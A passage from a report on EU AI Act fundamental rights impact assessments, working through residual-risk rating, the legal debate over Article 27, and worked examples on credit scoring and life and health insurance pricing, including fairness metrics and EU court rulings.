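The two positions are compatible if the team uses effort differently at each stage. In the first rating, the team uses it to decide what to work on first, since a harm that people can never undo deserves attention before one they can correct with a phone call. The positions conflict only when a team improves the remedy and then uses the lower effort to justify going ahead. A team can avoid this by keeping effort at its original level in the second rating and recording better remedies separately. The region should still simplify its appeals, because nine families will need them.

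The strict view goes too far on gravity. If the region switches to the milder version of its model, which only sends doubtful files to a clerk, the families face a short delay instead of a refusal. The region has then replaced a serious interference with a much smaller one, which may not violate any right at all, rather than accepted a violation and softened its effects.

### What can justify the harm that remains

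Some impact usually remains after the second rating, and the law sometimes permits it. An exclusion factor, such as a legal requirement or a competing right that prevails, can legally justify an impact but does not reduce it.

Mantelero's 2024 paper gives the example of an employer that tracks its drivers in real time. This affects the drivers' privacy whatever the employer's reason. If a road safety law requires lorries to record their position every three hours, the law can justify those records but not second-by-second tracking, because Mantelero and colleagues treat the risk as acceptable only to the extent that the system fulfils the legal requirement. A company that tracks its drivers merely to save fuel has no exclusion factor.

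When two rights compete, the team rates each one separately before weighing them against each other. The Catalan guide gives the example of AI video surveillance, which affects privacy, data protection and, if the cameras film a demonstration, freedom of assembly. Mantelero and colleagues think such a system may be proportionate in an area with a high crime rate but inappropriate where there is no such public interest. A passer-by loses the same amount of privacy in both places, however. If the team let the crime figures influence its privacy rating, the rating would be lower in the high-crime area and would hide how much privacy residents had lost. Separate ratings also let the team repeat the balancing if crime falls, without rating privacy again.

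Under Article 52 of the Charter, a limitation on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also serve a recognised general interest or protect other people's rights. Cost savings and effectiveness are therefore not enough on their own to justify a limitation. Effectiveness matters because a system that does not work can hardly be necessary, but even a very effective system may serve a purpose that does not justify the harm.

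Almost any useful system serves some right. In one of the Catalan pilots, on a platform for analysing how students learn, the assessors accepted some impact on privacy and data protection because of the benefits for the right to education. That may well have been reasonable, but a bank could make the same argument from Article 16 of the Charter, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business, and its cost savings would then count after all. The best protection against this is the necessity test. The bank would have to show that it could not run its business properly with a less harmful model, which is much harder than showing that the present model is profitable.

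### Proceed, redesign, do without AI, or stop

Neither the AI Act nor the Catalan guide specifies which level of residual risk is acceptable. Mantelero and colleagues have teams repeat the loop until the acceptability of the remaining risk is "satisfactory", which leaves the threshold to judgement. In the 2024 paper, Mantelero limits that judgement by ruling out usefulness and profit as reasons to accept a high risk. A team should therefore not proceed if the risk to a right is still rated high or very high and no exclusion factor applies.

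A medium rating is the hardest to act on. In the doll example, low likelihood and medium severity still gave a medium result. The lowest likelihood rating is low, so under that matrix no preventive measure could bring a harm of medium severity down to low. A team that accepted only low ratings would have to reject every system with such a harm, however rare, while one that accepted every medium rating would treat 120 wrongful refusals and 9 as equally tolerable. It makes more sense to set a limit on the harm itself, such as a maximum error rate for families with foreign certificates, and to set it before the second rating, when nobody yet knows which limits the system would meet.

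A team whose system fails this test can redesign it and repeat the assessment, provided the team has some idea of what is causing the harm. The team should also compare the system with its alternatives again, now that it knows what the safeguards cost. DPD en xarxa's combined form has a yes-or-no question near the start about whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results, but that is too early to settle this.

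In the family-aid case, suppose the region expected the model to save its clerks 900 hours a year. Counting the children by hand in 3,000 files, at ten minutes each, would take 500 hours and reduce the saving to 400. If a clearer application form would also save about 400 hours, the model would have no advantage over the form to weigh against the nine wrongful refusals.

If redesign fails and no alternative exists, the remaining option is to stop. Article 27 does not expressly require this, because the duty Parliament proposed was dropped during negotiations, but equality law and the GDPR still apply to a deployer that carries on. An organisation that has already paid for its system will be reluctant to abandon it. The Spanish consumer federation CECU calls for full mitigation plans and a record of decisions, so that others can review them. Such a record would be most useful where a team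 went ahead with a medium rating, because the method gives the least guidance for those cases.

### Monitoring and new assessments

Monitoring can begin before launch. Mantelero and colleagues suggest that a team test several designs and use the results to choose the most suitable. Once the system is in use, the team checks whether the measures still work and whether the ratings still hold. The guide calls for a new assessment when technology, society or the specific context of use changes. Such changes may also raise concerns about rights that the team had not considered.

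The risk can change even if the model stays the same. If more families arrive from abroad and the number with foreign certificates rises from 3,000 to 11,000 of the 20,000, the fault could affect 55% of the group, raising exposure from medium to high. The hand count might also become a formality if the same clerks had 11,000 files instead of 3,000. The region would also need a new assessment if it started using the model to look for fraud.

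Most of these changes happen gradually, so a team that waits for an obvious event may never reassess. It can instead reassess when results are much worse than it predicted. The region expected 9 wrongful refusals a year, so if 40 families win their appeals in the first six months, the hand count is not working as planned. Appeals will not reveal every wrongful refusal, because some families will not know that the refusal was a mistake. Checking a random sample of refusals would catch some of the rest.

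### What "materialisation" means in Article 27

It is unclear how much of this the AI Act requires of the deployers it covers. Article 27(1)(f) requires them to describe the measures they will take "in the case of the materialisation of those risks". The phrase could refer to harm that has already occurred or to a risk identified in the assessment.

In ordinary language, a risk materialises when the harm happens. On that reading, the region could describe its appeals procedure without mentioning the hand count. The article's reference to complaint mechanisms supports this reading, because people complain after something has gone wrong. The history of the text also supports it, since Parliament had asked for a plan to reduce the harms and the final Act does not require one.

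In the 2024 paper, Mantelero describes this reading and rejects it, arguing that the provision covers risks the assessor has foreseen, so the deployer must set out how it will prevent or reduce them. The Catalan guide accordingly places Article 27(1)(f) under prevention and mitigation. The timing of the assessment supports this view. The deployer must finish the assessment before first use, which would achieve little if the deployer could identify a serious risk and then wait until someone was harmed before acting. The Act's preamble also supports it, since its examples of these measures include human oversight, which can stop a wrongful refusal before it is sent.

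In its April 2025 statement, ENNHRI urged the Commission to emphasize that these assessments exist primarily to prevent violations. This supports Mantelero's position, but it also suggests that the text does not make the point clearly enough.

Mantelero's reading better fits the provision's purpose, though the literal one is closer to its wording. A court is unlikely to settle this before the duty begins in December 2027. A careful deployer can satisfy both readings by describing the hand count as well as the appeal. The dispute matters most for deployers that want to do the minimum, and in practice the AI Office may decide it by how it words one question in the final template. If the question covers only what the deployer will do after harm occurs, many deployers will describe only a complaints desk.

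## Worked example: a credit-scoring system

Rijo reports that Annex I of the research note lists AI credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumer protection. The Charter gives an assessor little detail on this right, because Article 38 only requires EU policies to ensure a high level of consumer protection. Legislation specifies what lenders must check and what they must tell people. Other rights are also at stake, because a refusal can discriminate, rely on data the lender should never have used, and leave the applicant with no way to challenge it.

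### From application to decision

A scoring model uses details such as income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability that an applicant will default within a set period, often a year. It learns from data on past borrowers which details tended to come before a default. The lender usually converts the probability into a score and compares it with a cut-off, then approves the loan, refuses it or passes the file to an officer.

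The cut-off depends on how much the lender gains when a loan is repaid and loses when it is not. Suppose a lender earns €80 if the borrower repays and loses €600 if the borrower defaults. With a default probability of p, lending is profitable on average only if 80(1 − p) is greater than 600p, so p must be below about 11.8%. The lender will therefore refuse an applicant with a 12% risk of default, although 88 out of 100 such applicants would repay.

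Even an accurate model rejects many applicants who would have repaid. An assessor has to find out whether this happens more often to some groups than others, and whether bad data is the cause.

### How a score can wrong people

A lender can learn whether people repay only by lending to them. If its officers turned down most applicants from one district for years, the model's training data will include few reliable borrowers from there, and the model's own refusals will keep that number low.

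People with little or no credit history have a similar problem. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) explains that lenders call them "thin file" applicants. Other data, such as a record of rent payments, can give a fairer picture of what they can afford, but a model can misread that data too.

Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, identify other groups at risk. Older people may look less creditworthy because their income drops at retirement, and disabled people because poor health has interrupted their work. Most of the paper's authors work for the Italian lender Intesa Sanpaolo.

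Deleting ethnic origin from the data does not solve the problem, because other details can stand in for it. A postcode, a type of job and a recent first bank account may together identify migrants quite well, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* warns that a system may reproduce racism without its designers realising.

Stand-ins for protected traits also make discrimination law harder to apply. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a case about a car loan, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person's country of birth is not enough on its own to establish ethnic origin. If an assessor finds that a model disadvantages people born abroad, the finding is serious, but a lawyer still has to work out which ground of discrimination it falls under.

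Some refusals result from mistakes. A credit register may mix up the records of two people with the same name or still show a debt that someone paid off years ago. If the refusal letter says only that the score was too low, the applicant has no reason to suspect a mistake and may apply to the next lender with the error still on record.

### Evidence from 20,000 applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested several models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The twelve-month default rate was 15.2%. The models did not use sensitive attributes.

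The study's main measure of fairness is the disparate-impact ratio:

disparate-impact ratio = approval rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

A ratio of 1 means the lender approves both groups at the same rate. If it approves 60% of the comparison group, a ratio of 0.67 means it approves about 40% of the disadvantaged group. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but EU law sets no such threshold.

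The study measures accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio | Approvals in the disadvantaged group if the lender approves 60% of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 | 40% |
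| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 | 35% |
| After reweighing | 1.1 points lower than before | 0.85 | 51% |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 | 50% |

Logistic regression is a simple model that adds up weighted factors, and its results are fairly easy to explain. It disadvantaged the group even though it was given no sensitive attribute, which is good evidence that stand-ins for such attributes affect the results. The neural network predicted defaults better but widened the gap.

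Reweighing changes how much each past borrower counts in training, so that group membership is no longer correlated with defaulting. Suppose 850 of 1,000 past borrowers repaid, including 150 of the 200 in the disadvantaged group. At the average rate, 170 of those 200 would have repaid, so each of the 150 who did gets a weight of 170/150, or 1.13. Each of the 50 who defaulted gets a weight of 30/50, or 0.6. This makes the model less likely to treat signs of group membership as signs of risk.

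Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. After debiasing, Alcarva's model was fairer and more accurate than the plain logistic regression. A lender therefore cannot assume that treating applicants more equally requires giving up most of its model's accuracy.

A low ratio does not by itself prove that a model is wrong, because one group may default more often, for instance if its members earn less. Differences in default rates cannot so easily explain the study's other main result, that among applicants who would repay, the logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group 16.5 percentage points less often.

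The results come from a single lender. Because Alcarva defines the disadvantaged group by ethnic and socioeconomic features together, the results cannot show how much of the gap relates to ethnicity and how much to poverty, which matters because the Charter treats the two differently. The drop of 1.1 AUC points is also a poor guide to the financial cost, since a small loss of accuracy near the cut-off could be expensive.

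Both methods require data on who belongs to the group during training. The GDPR protects data on ethnic origin especially strictly, but the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under tight conditions. A lender that has never collected this data may be unable to tell whether its model discriminates.

### The law on credit scores

Point 5(b) of Annex III classifies credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection. Many lenders check for fraud before they score an application, and an applicant stopped by the fraud check goes without the loan just as if the score had been too low. A lender that lets its fraud system handle more and more doubtful applicants would leave those applicants out of its FRIA, so a reviewer should ask how many refusals come from each system.

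The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. A lender may make such a decision only if it is necessary for the contract, authorised by law or made with the applicant's explicit consent. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Wery (2023), in *Le credit scoring est-il un profilage et/ou une décision automatisée ?*, points out that profiling and fully automated decisions are closely related but not identical. This left it unclear which of them a credit score was.

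The Court of Justice ruled on this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the agency would not owe one for a decision it had not made and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated it.

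The ruling concerned an outside agency, but it is also relevant to a bank with its own model. If officers follow the score in nearly every case, the bank will find it hard to show that they really make the decisions.

A second ruling dealt with what a refused person can learn. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the Court held on 27 February 2025 that the company responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a list of every step in the calculation meets this standard.

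The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's monthly repayments on other debts had been €150 lower. If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation.

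The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further and bars lenders from assessing creditworthiness with sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, or with data from social networks. If the assessment involves automated processing, consumers can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have a person review the decision. These rights apply even when the assessment is only partly automated, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an officer approve each result.

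It is less certain that explanations help, and SmarterArticles describes several research papers from 2026 that give reasons for doubt. A Polish legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three researchers in Germany show that the most popular methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. These methods describe how the model reached its result, so they can correctly report that a missing credit record lowered someone's score without showing whether that person would have repaid. But even a limited explanation is useful against mistakes in the data, because an applicant who learns that the lender counted a debt twice can do something about it.

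### One lender, four rights

The lender in this example is hypothetical, and all its figures and ratings are invented. The example uses the matrices as they worked for the internet-connected doll, and combines two equal ratings into a result at the same level.

An online lender receives 40,000 applications a year for loans of up to €5,000 and refuses 18,000 of them. It now uses a simple points table and wants to replace it with a neural network. In the first comparison of alternatives, the network predicts defaults better than the table, so the project continues.

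The team lists the people affected and finds that 5,000 applicants a year have thin files. They include 2,850 of the 3,000 applicants who moved to the country in the past three years. The team decides to rate four rights: non-discrimination (Article 21 of the Charter), data protection (Article 8), consumer protection (Article 38) and access to a remedy (Article 47).

For non-discrimination, the team runs the network on past borrowers who repaid in full. The network would have refused 55% of the recent arrivals with thin files and 20% of the other borrowers, so the team rates the probability of harm high. It measures exposure against the 3,000 recent arrivals, because their right is at stake. Exposure is very high because 95% of them have thin files. The lawyer rates gravity high because most of these people are foreign nationals, and the Consumer Credit Directive prohibits discrimination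 against legal residents on grounds of nationality. Effort is medium because the recent arrivals can usually borrow elsewhere at a higher price.

Data protection is less of a concern at this stage. The network uses only the application form and the credit register. The team checks 500 files and finds six with errors, mostly old addresses that people can easily correct. It rates all four variables low.

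The problem for consumer protection is that the network predicts which borrowers will default, so it does not identify those who repay by going without heating. In a survey, 18% of the lender's borrowers reported cutting back on essentials to keep up with repayments. The team rates all four variables medium.

To assess access to a remedy, the team looks at the refusal letter, which gives no reason except that the score was too low. All 18,000 refused applicants would receive it, and hardly any could work out from it whether the lender had made a mistake. Probability and exposure are very high. Gravity is high because people cannot contest a decision they do not understand, and effort is medium because they can still obtain the reasons by complaining to an authority.

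| | Non-discrimination | Data protection | Consumer protection | Access to a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | High | Low | Medium | Very high |
| Exposure | Very high | Low | Medium | Very high |
| **Likelihood** | **Very high** | **Low** | **Medium** | **Very high** |
| Gravity | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Effort | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Severity** | **Medium** | **Low** | **Medium** | **Medium** |
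| **Result** | **High** | **Low** | **Medium** | **High** |

The team starts with non-discrimination. It lets applicants with little credit history share twelve months of bank transactions, which show whether they pay their rent and bills on time. An officer who does not see the network's score assesses applicants who cannot or do not want to share their transactions.

In a second trial, the network refuses 22% of reliable recent arrivals who share their transactions, almost the same rate as for other borrowers. The officers refuse 28% of those who don't. About 900 of the 3,000 recent arrivals would go to an officer, so the remaining disadvantage affects 30% of the group. Probability and exposure both fall to medium, and so does the final level.

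The same measure weakens data protection. Bank transactions can reveal a visit to a clinic, a donation to a church or a trade union fee, and the lender is not allowed to use such information to assess creditworthiness. It filters these payments out, but the filter misses some in 7% of accounts. The team rates probability medium, exposure low, gravity high and effort medium. These ratings make likelihood low and severity medium, so the level for data protection rises from low to medium.

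Next, the team rewrites the refusal letter to give the main reasons and the smallest change that would have led to approval. It tests the letter on volunteers, using files with a deliberate mistake, and 35% of them still miss it. In 4,500 of the 18,000 refusals, the decision rests mainly on an outside agency's score, which the lender cannot explain. Probability and exposure for access to a remedy both fall to medium, and the level falls from high to medium.

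### What an average would have hidden

Suppose the lender's board asks for one figure, and the team numbers the levels from 1 for low to 4 for very high.

| | Before any measure | With transaction data | With transaction data and new letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | High (3) | Medium (2) | Medium (2) |
| Data protection | Low (1) | Medium (2) | Medium (2) |
| Consumer protection | Medium (2) | Medium (2) | Medium (2) |
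| Access to a remedy | High (3) | High (3) | Medium (2) |
| **Average** | **2.25** | **2.25** | **2.00** |

Before any measure is taken, the average risk is close to medium, although two rights are at high risk. Using the transaction data does not change the average. A board that saw only the average would conclude that this measure had achieved nothing, and could not discuss whether the large reduction in discrimination was worth the new risk to privacy.

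Separate ratings can also obscure a breach of the law. With both measures in place every right is at medium, but the lender cannot proceed on that basis, because it still cannot explain 4,500 refusals and the Consumer Credit Directive gives each of those applicants a right to an explanation on request. No rating can excuse a clear breach of the law, so the lender has to obtain reasons from the agency or stop relying on its score. Even if this brought exposure down to low, the level for access to a remedy would stay at medium, as it did for safety in the doll example.

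The team then looks for exclusion factors. The law requires lenders to assess creditworthiness. This duty can justify collecting data on income and spending, but not keeping records of payments that the filter misses or refusing reliable borrowers because they recently moved to the country.

Before the second trial, the team set a limit for non-discrimination. Among people who repaid, the refusal rate for recent arrivals may be at most ten percentage points higher than for others. The gap was 35 points at first. It is now 2 points for those who share their transactions and 8 points for those who see an officer, so the system meets the limit.

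Consumer protection has not improved, because neither measure targeted it. The lender could use the transaction data to spot applicants who would struggle to pay for essentials, and offer them a smaller loan or none. That would probably raise the refusal rate among poorer applicants, so the team would have to rate non-discrimination again.

Before deciding, the team compares the alternatives a second time. Officers would have to assess 1,600 thin files a year, which would take 800 hours at half an hour each. If the old points table did nearly as well with the same measures, the lender would have little reason to prefer the network, whose decisions are harder to explain.

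If the lender chooses the network, monitoring will be difficult because the lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and follow their repayments. This costs some money in defaults, but without it the lender could check the network's predictions only for applicants scored above the cut-off.

### FRIAct and LoanLens

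Cosentini and colleagues take the opposite view on numbers in their method, FRIAct. Seven of the ten authors work for the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the other three are academic lawyers at Bocconi University and the Católica Global School of Law. They try out FRIAct on LoanLens, a fictitious credit-scoring system that they designed to be realistic.

FRIAct starts with a questionnaire. Most answers in its technical part carry a risk level from 1 to 10, and the average over all sections gives an overall indicator. Some answers stop the assessment until someone changes the system, for example if staff cannot override its decisions. A matrix then gives each right its own score:

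- severity = (intensity + effort of remediation) ÷ 2
- probability of occurrence = (likelihood + robustness) ÷ 2
- impact significance = severity × probability of occurrence

Each component runs from 1 to 10. Robustness measures the system's error rate and counts only after launch. Before launch, likelihood alone gives the probability of occurrence. The final score for each right combines the questionnaire, rescaled to 100, with the matrix:

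FRIAct score = 0.3 × questionnaire indicator + 0.7 × impact significance

A system passes if its score is below 50, needs mitigation or monitoring from 50 up to 75, and cannot go ahead as planned at 75 or more. Cosentini and colleagues call the weights arbitrary and offer the thresholds as a starting point.

In the LoanLens example, a bank already uses a machine-learning model to score customers from 1 to 100. The bank is adding a chatbot, built on an outside supplier's generative AI, that reports the score to loan officers and answers their questions about the customer's documents. The officers make the final decision and must give reasons if they depart from the score. The bank expects about a thousand applications a week.

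The assessment covers nine rights, and LoanLens passes easily on all of them:

| Right | Score before launch | Score after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 13.5 | 18.6 |
| Right to marry and found a family | 12.1 | 16.5 |
| Rights of the elderly | 12.45 | 17.03 |
| Integration of persons with disabilities | 13.5 | 18.6 |
| Range for all nine rights | 12.1–13.5 | 16.5–18.6 |

The nine rights that Cosentini and colleagues selected for LoanLens do not include non-discrimination, data protection, consumer protection or access to a remedy. FRIAct can cover all the rights in the Charter, and its guide to the matrix includes questions on data protection and remedies. The researchers also warn in their own questionnaire that biased data can disadvantage people because of race, ethnicity or gender. Yet they rated the right to marry and left out discrimination, the most obvious danger in credit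 scoring.

Human oversight is a major reason the scores are low. The team gave intensity the maximum of 10 for dignity, because a wrongful refusal can seriously damage a person's sense of worth. But it set effort at 2 and likelihood at 1 for every right, reasoning that officers would catch and correct mistakes. Oversight also received the best possible mark in the questionnaire, so the same safeguard lowers the score in three places.

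A likelihood of 1 means that the harm would occur only in exceptional conditions. Yet the scoring model needs only 80% accuracy to go into use, and at that level it could misjudge 200 of the thousand applications each week. For the likelihood to be 1, the officers would have to notice nearly all the wrongful refusals among them. LoanLens is hypothetical, so there is no evidence that they would. An officer with a queue of files may well go along with the score, which is the situation the SCHUFA ruling addressed.

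The formula is also lenient enough to pass a system that is almost certain to cause the worst possible harm to dignity. If likelihood rose from 1 to 9, which FRIAct defines as "almost certain", and the intensity, effort and questionnaire results for dignity stayed the same, impact significance would be 6 × 9 = 54. The score would be 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 54 = 47.1, which is a pass.

The questionnaire supplies 9.3 of the 13.5 points for dignity, although the matrix is supposed to count for 70% of the score. The questionnaire adds the same 9.3 points to every right, which is why the nine scores differ little. FRIAct does not average across rights, so a low risk to one right cannot offset a high risk to another, which is the kind of compensation Mantelero objects to most. But it multiplies and averages ordinal ratings, and its results look more precise than the judgements behind them.

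The questionnaire includes a question about whether the affected person can understand the system's output, which the team marked as not applicable. That answer deserves more attention than any of the scores. It makes sense from the bank's point of view, because customers never use the chatbot, but since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* it is inadequate for a bank that refuses someone a loan.

FRIAct's openness is still an advantage. Cosentini and colleagues published their formulas, the completed questionnaire and the reasons for each rating, so anyone can find these weaknesses with simple arithmetic.

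## Worked example: pricing life and health insurance

The other financial use that Rijo found in the note's Annex I is the pricing of life and health insurance. Most steps of the lending example also work for an insurer. But while a lender that refuses someone who would have repaid has misjudged that person, an insurer that charges a customer with diabetes more may have predicted the cost of treatment accurately. Insurance pricing is meant to treat people differently according to their risk, so the assessor has to work out which differences the law forbids and which are lawful but still unfair.

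### How insurers set a premium

An insurer starts from what it expects to pay out:

premium = expected claims + expenses + profit margin

Suppose 2 in 1,000 customers of a certain age die within a year, and each policy pays €100,000. Expected claims are €200 per customer. With €50 for expenses and profit, the premium is €250.

Nobody can observe one person's probability of dying, so insurers group people by characteristics such as age, smoking and answers to a health questionnaire. AI can find smaller groups by combining many details. It can also use new data, such as fitness tracker readings, until each customer in effect has an individual price.

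Few health insurers had gone that far by 2023. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, surveyed 209 insurers for its *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024). Only 7% offered health cover linked to sensors, compared with 17% for car cover, and some used the data only to give advice. Health and life insurers wanted more data, including life expectancy by postcode and records from public health systems. They may not get all of it, because the 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space forbids using data obtained through its research channel to raise people's premiums or exclude them from cover.

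In the same survey, 24% of life insurers and 50% of non-life insurers used AI of some kind (EIOPA, 2024). In February, EIOPA (2026) published a newer survey of 347 insurers that covers only generative AI. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% of the insurers used it and another 23% planned to adopt it within three years. Most applications were still trials, and 64% were internal tools, such as those that extract data from medical reports. Neither survey's headline figures show how many insurers let AI set prices.

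### What point 5(c) covers

Point 5(c) of Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing together, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that either task is enough for a system to fall under the point. Risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer cover and on what terms, including exclusions and limits.

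| AI system | Point 5(c)? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews life insurance applications using age, health and family history | Yes | The result guides acceptance and conditions |
| Predicts medical costs for a risk group and sets its premium | Yes | Group prices still apply to individuals |
| Assesses applicants for long-term care, accident or sickness cover | Yes | These count as health insurance |
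| Prices a policy that repays a loan if the borrower dies | Yes | It is life insurance, whatever its purpose |
| Prices car or home insurance | No | Neither is life or health insurance |
| Prices an insurance-based investment product | No | The draft excludes these products |
| Checks health claims and calculates payments | No | Claims management is a separate task |
| Helps to design a new life product | No | It evaluates no individual |

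Unlike the rule for lending, point 5(c) has no exception for fraud detection. If a pricing system also looks for fraud, the whole system is high-risk. A fraud tool falls outside point 5(c) only if it is a separate system.

Excluding claims management is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. The European Commission concedes that a claims management system may affect whether people can benefit from their cover. A patient whose insurer wrongly rejects a claim for surgery may be worse off than one who pays €10 a month too much, yet only the pricing system needs a FRIA under point 5(c).

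A second boundary concerns what counts as AI. Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, have long used generalised linear models, which combine the separate effects of factors such as age and smoking. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe asks the Commission to confirm that these models and mortality tables are not AI systems. Earlier Commission guidelines support this view by excluding systems that speed up or approximate established methods such as linear or logistic regression.

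If the actuaries succeed, an insurer could avoid a FRIA by keeping a traditional model. That would be a defensible reading of the Act, but it would not make the prices fair. In the lending study described earlier, Alcarva's plain logistic regression disadvantaged one group without using any sensitive attribute.

Hadjistyllis also proposes counting an actuary's formal approval as meaningful human oversight. This is less convincing because, under EU insurance law, actuaries give an opinion on the overall underwriting policy. They could approve a sound model without noticing that it had mispriced one customer.

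### When accurate statistics are no defence

Women live longer than men on average, so life insurers used to charge men and women different premiums. A 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services banned such differences in new contracts from 21 December 2007. But it let member states keep the differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of this exception for life insurance.

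The *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010) advised the EU's Court of Justice to strike the exception down. Kokott argued that habits, work and social conditions also affect life expectancy, and that insurers used sex largely because it was easy to record. In her view, that convenience could not justify judging people by a characteristic they cannot change.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached the same result on narrower grounds in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2011). The court held that the exception was incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the Charter because it had no time limit and so worked against lawmakers' aim of ending price differences between men and women. The ban on sex-based differences took full effect on 21 December 2012, the date the European Women's Lobby (2011) had reported the day after the ruling.

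*Test-Achats* does not make every statistical difference unlawful, and insurers still price by age. It does show that an insurer cannot defend a forbidden difference merely by proving that its figures are right. For other characteristics, the rules are less uniform:

| Characteristic | Rule | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin | Directive 2000/43 bans discrimination in access to services, with no exception for actuarial data | How to treat details that correlate with origin |
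| Disability | The UN disability convention, which binds the EU, requires "fair and reasonable" health and life insurance | When a higher premium is reasonable |
| Genetic data | The Charter bans discrimination on genetic features, and the GDPR gives genetic data special protection | Whether insurers may ask for test results, which national laws decide differently |
| Past cancer | Under the new Consumer Credit Directive, insurers may not use a diagnosis for loan-related policies after a set period, at most 15 years from the end of treatment | Other illnesses and other kinds of insurance |

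National rules can be detailed. Germany, for example, generally forbids insurers to ask for genetic test results, except for life policies worth more than €300,000. An assessor working for an insurer that operates in several countries therefore needs to check each country's law separately.

### Separating risk from its stand-ins

As in lending, a model can break these rules through stand-ins, for example by inferring past cancer from a long employment gap. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) repeats a test that the Commission devised after *Test-Achats*. An insurer should remove a stand-in for a protected characteristic unless it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Car insurers may price by engine size, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, but not by the driver's height or weight, which mostly reveal the driver's sex.

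Many details contain both kinds of information. A postcode may predict higher medical costs both because local hospitals charge more and because more members of a minority live there. Actuarial researchers have proposed a calculation, the discrimination-free premium, that separates the two.

A hypothetical insurer serves two districts, and a quarter of its customers live in District A. A minority group makes up 20% of all customers and has higher medical costs, perhaps because its members do harder physical work.

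| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of a minority customer | €1,500 | €1,400 |
| Expected cost of another customer | €900 | €800 |
| Minority share of customers | 50% | 10% |
| Price from a model that never sees ethnic origin | €1,200 | €860 |
| Discrimination-free premium | €1,020 | €920 |

The ordinary model averages the two costs using each district's own mix of customers. In District A, that gives 0.5 × 1,500 + 0.5 × 900 = €1,200. The discrimination-free premium uses the mix among all customers, which in District A gives 0.2 × 1,500 + 0.8 × 900 = €1,020. The gap between the two districts' premiums shrinks from €340 to €100, which is the difference in local costs. In this example, both sets of prices bring in an average of €945 per customer.

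The insurer needs data on customers' ethnic origin to build the model, though not to quote this price to a new customer. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) proposes a way to do this with data that a privacy mechanism has deliberately altered. For instance, software could flip each customer's yes-or-no answer about belonging to a minority with a probability of 20%. A true minority share of 20% would then appear as 32%, and the insurer could calculate the true share without knowing which answers were flipped.

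The method removes the effect of a characteristic that someone has already decided to protect, but it cannot be used to determine whether chronic illness, for example, should be protected.

### Evidence from car insurance

The best European evidence of discriminatory insurance prices comes from car insurance. Fabris and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), collected quotes from a popular comparison website for invented drivers, changing details such as sex and birthplace while keeping the rest the same. Sex and birthplace both had a direct and sizeable effect on prices, despite the rules against using them. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos was quoted €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. Drivers with riskier profiles also tended to receive fewer quotes. For part of the sample, the researchers confirmed the effects of sex and birthplace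 on one insurer's own website.

This design is strong because only the tested detail can explain the difference between two matched quotes. However, it does not show what kind of model produced the quotes, so AI may not have been responsible for the difference.

A British study suggests that car insurance prices vary with race through stand-ins such as postcode rather than through direct use of race. In 2022 the charity Citizens Advice sent mystery shoppers to ask for quotes. White shoppers and shoppers of colour in the same postcode got similar quotes, but prices were at least £280 a year higher in areas where most residents were people of colour. Some of that gap may reflect differences in accidents or theft, and a calculation like the one above would have to establish whether it does.

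Neither study covers life or health insurance, where such an audit would be harder because quotes often depend on a medical questionnaire. The evidence of discrimination is therefore strongest for a product outside point 5(c), for which the Act does not require a private insurer to carry out a FRIA.

### EIOPA's opinion

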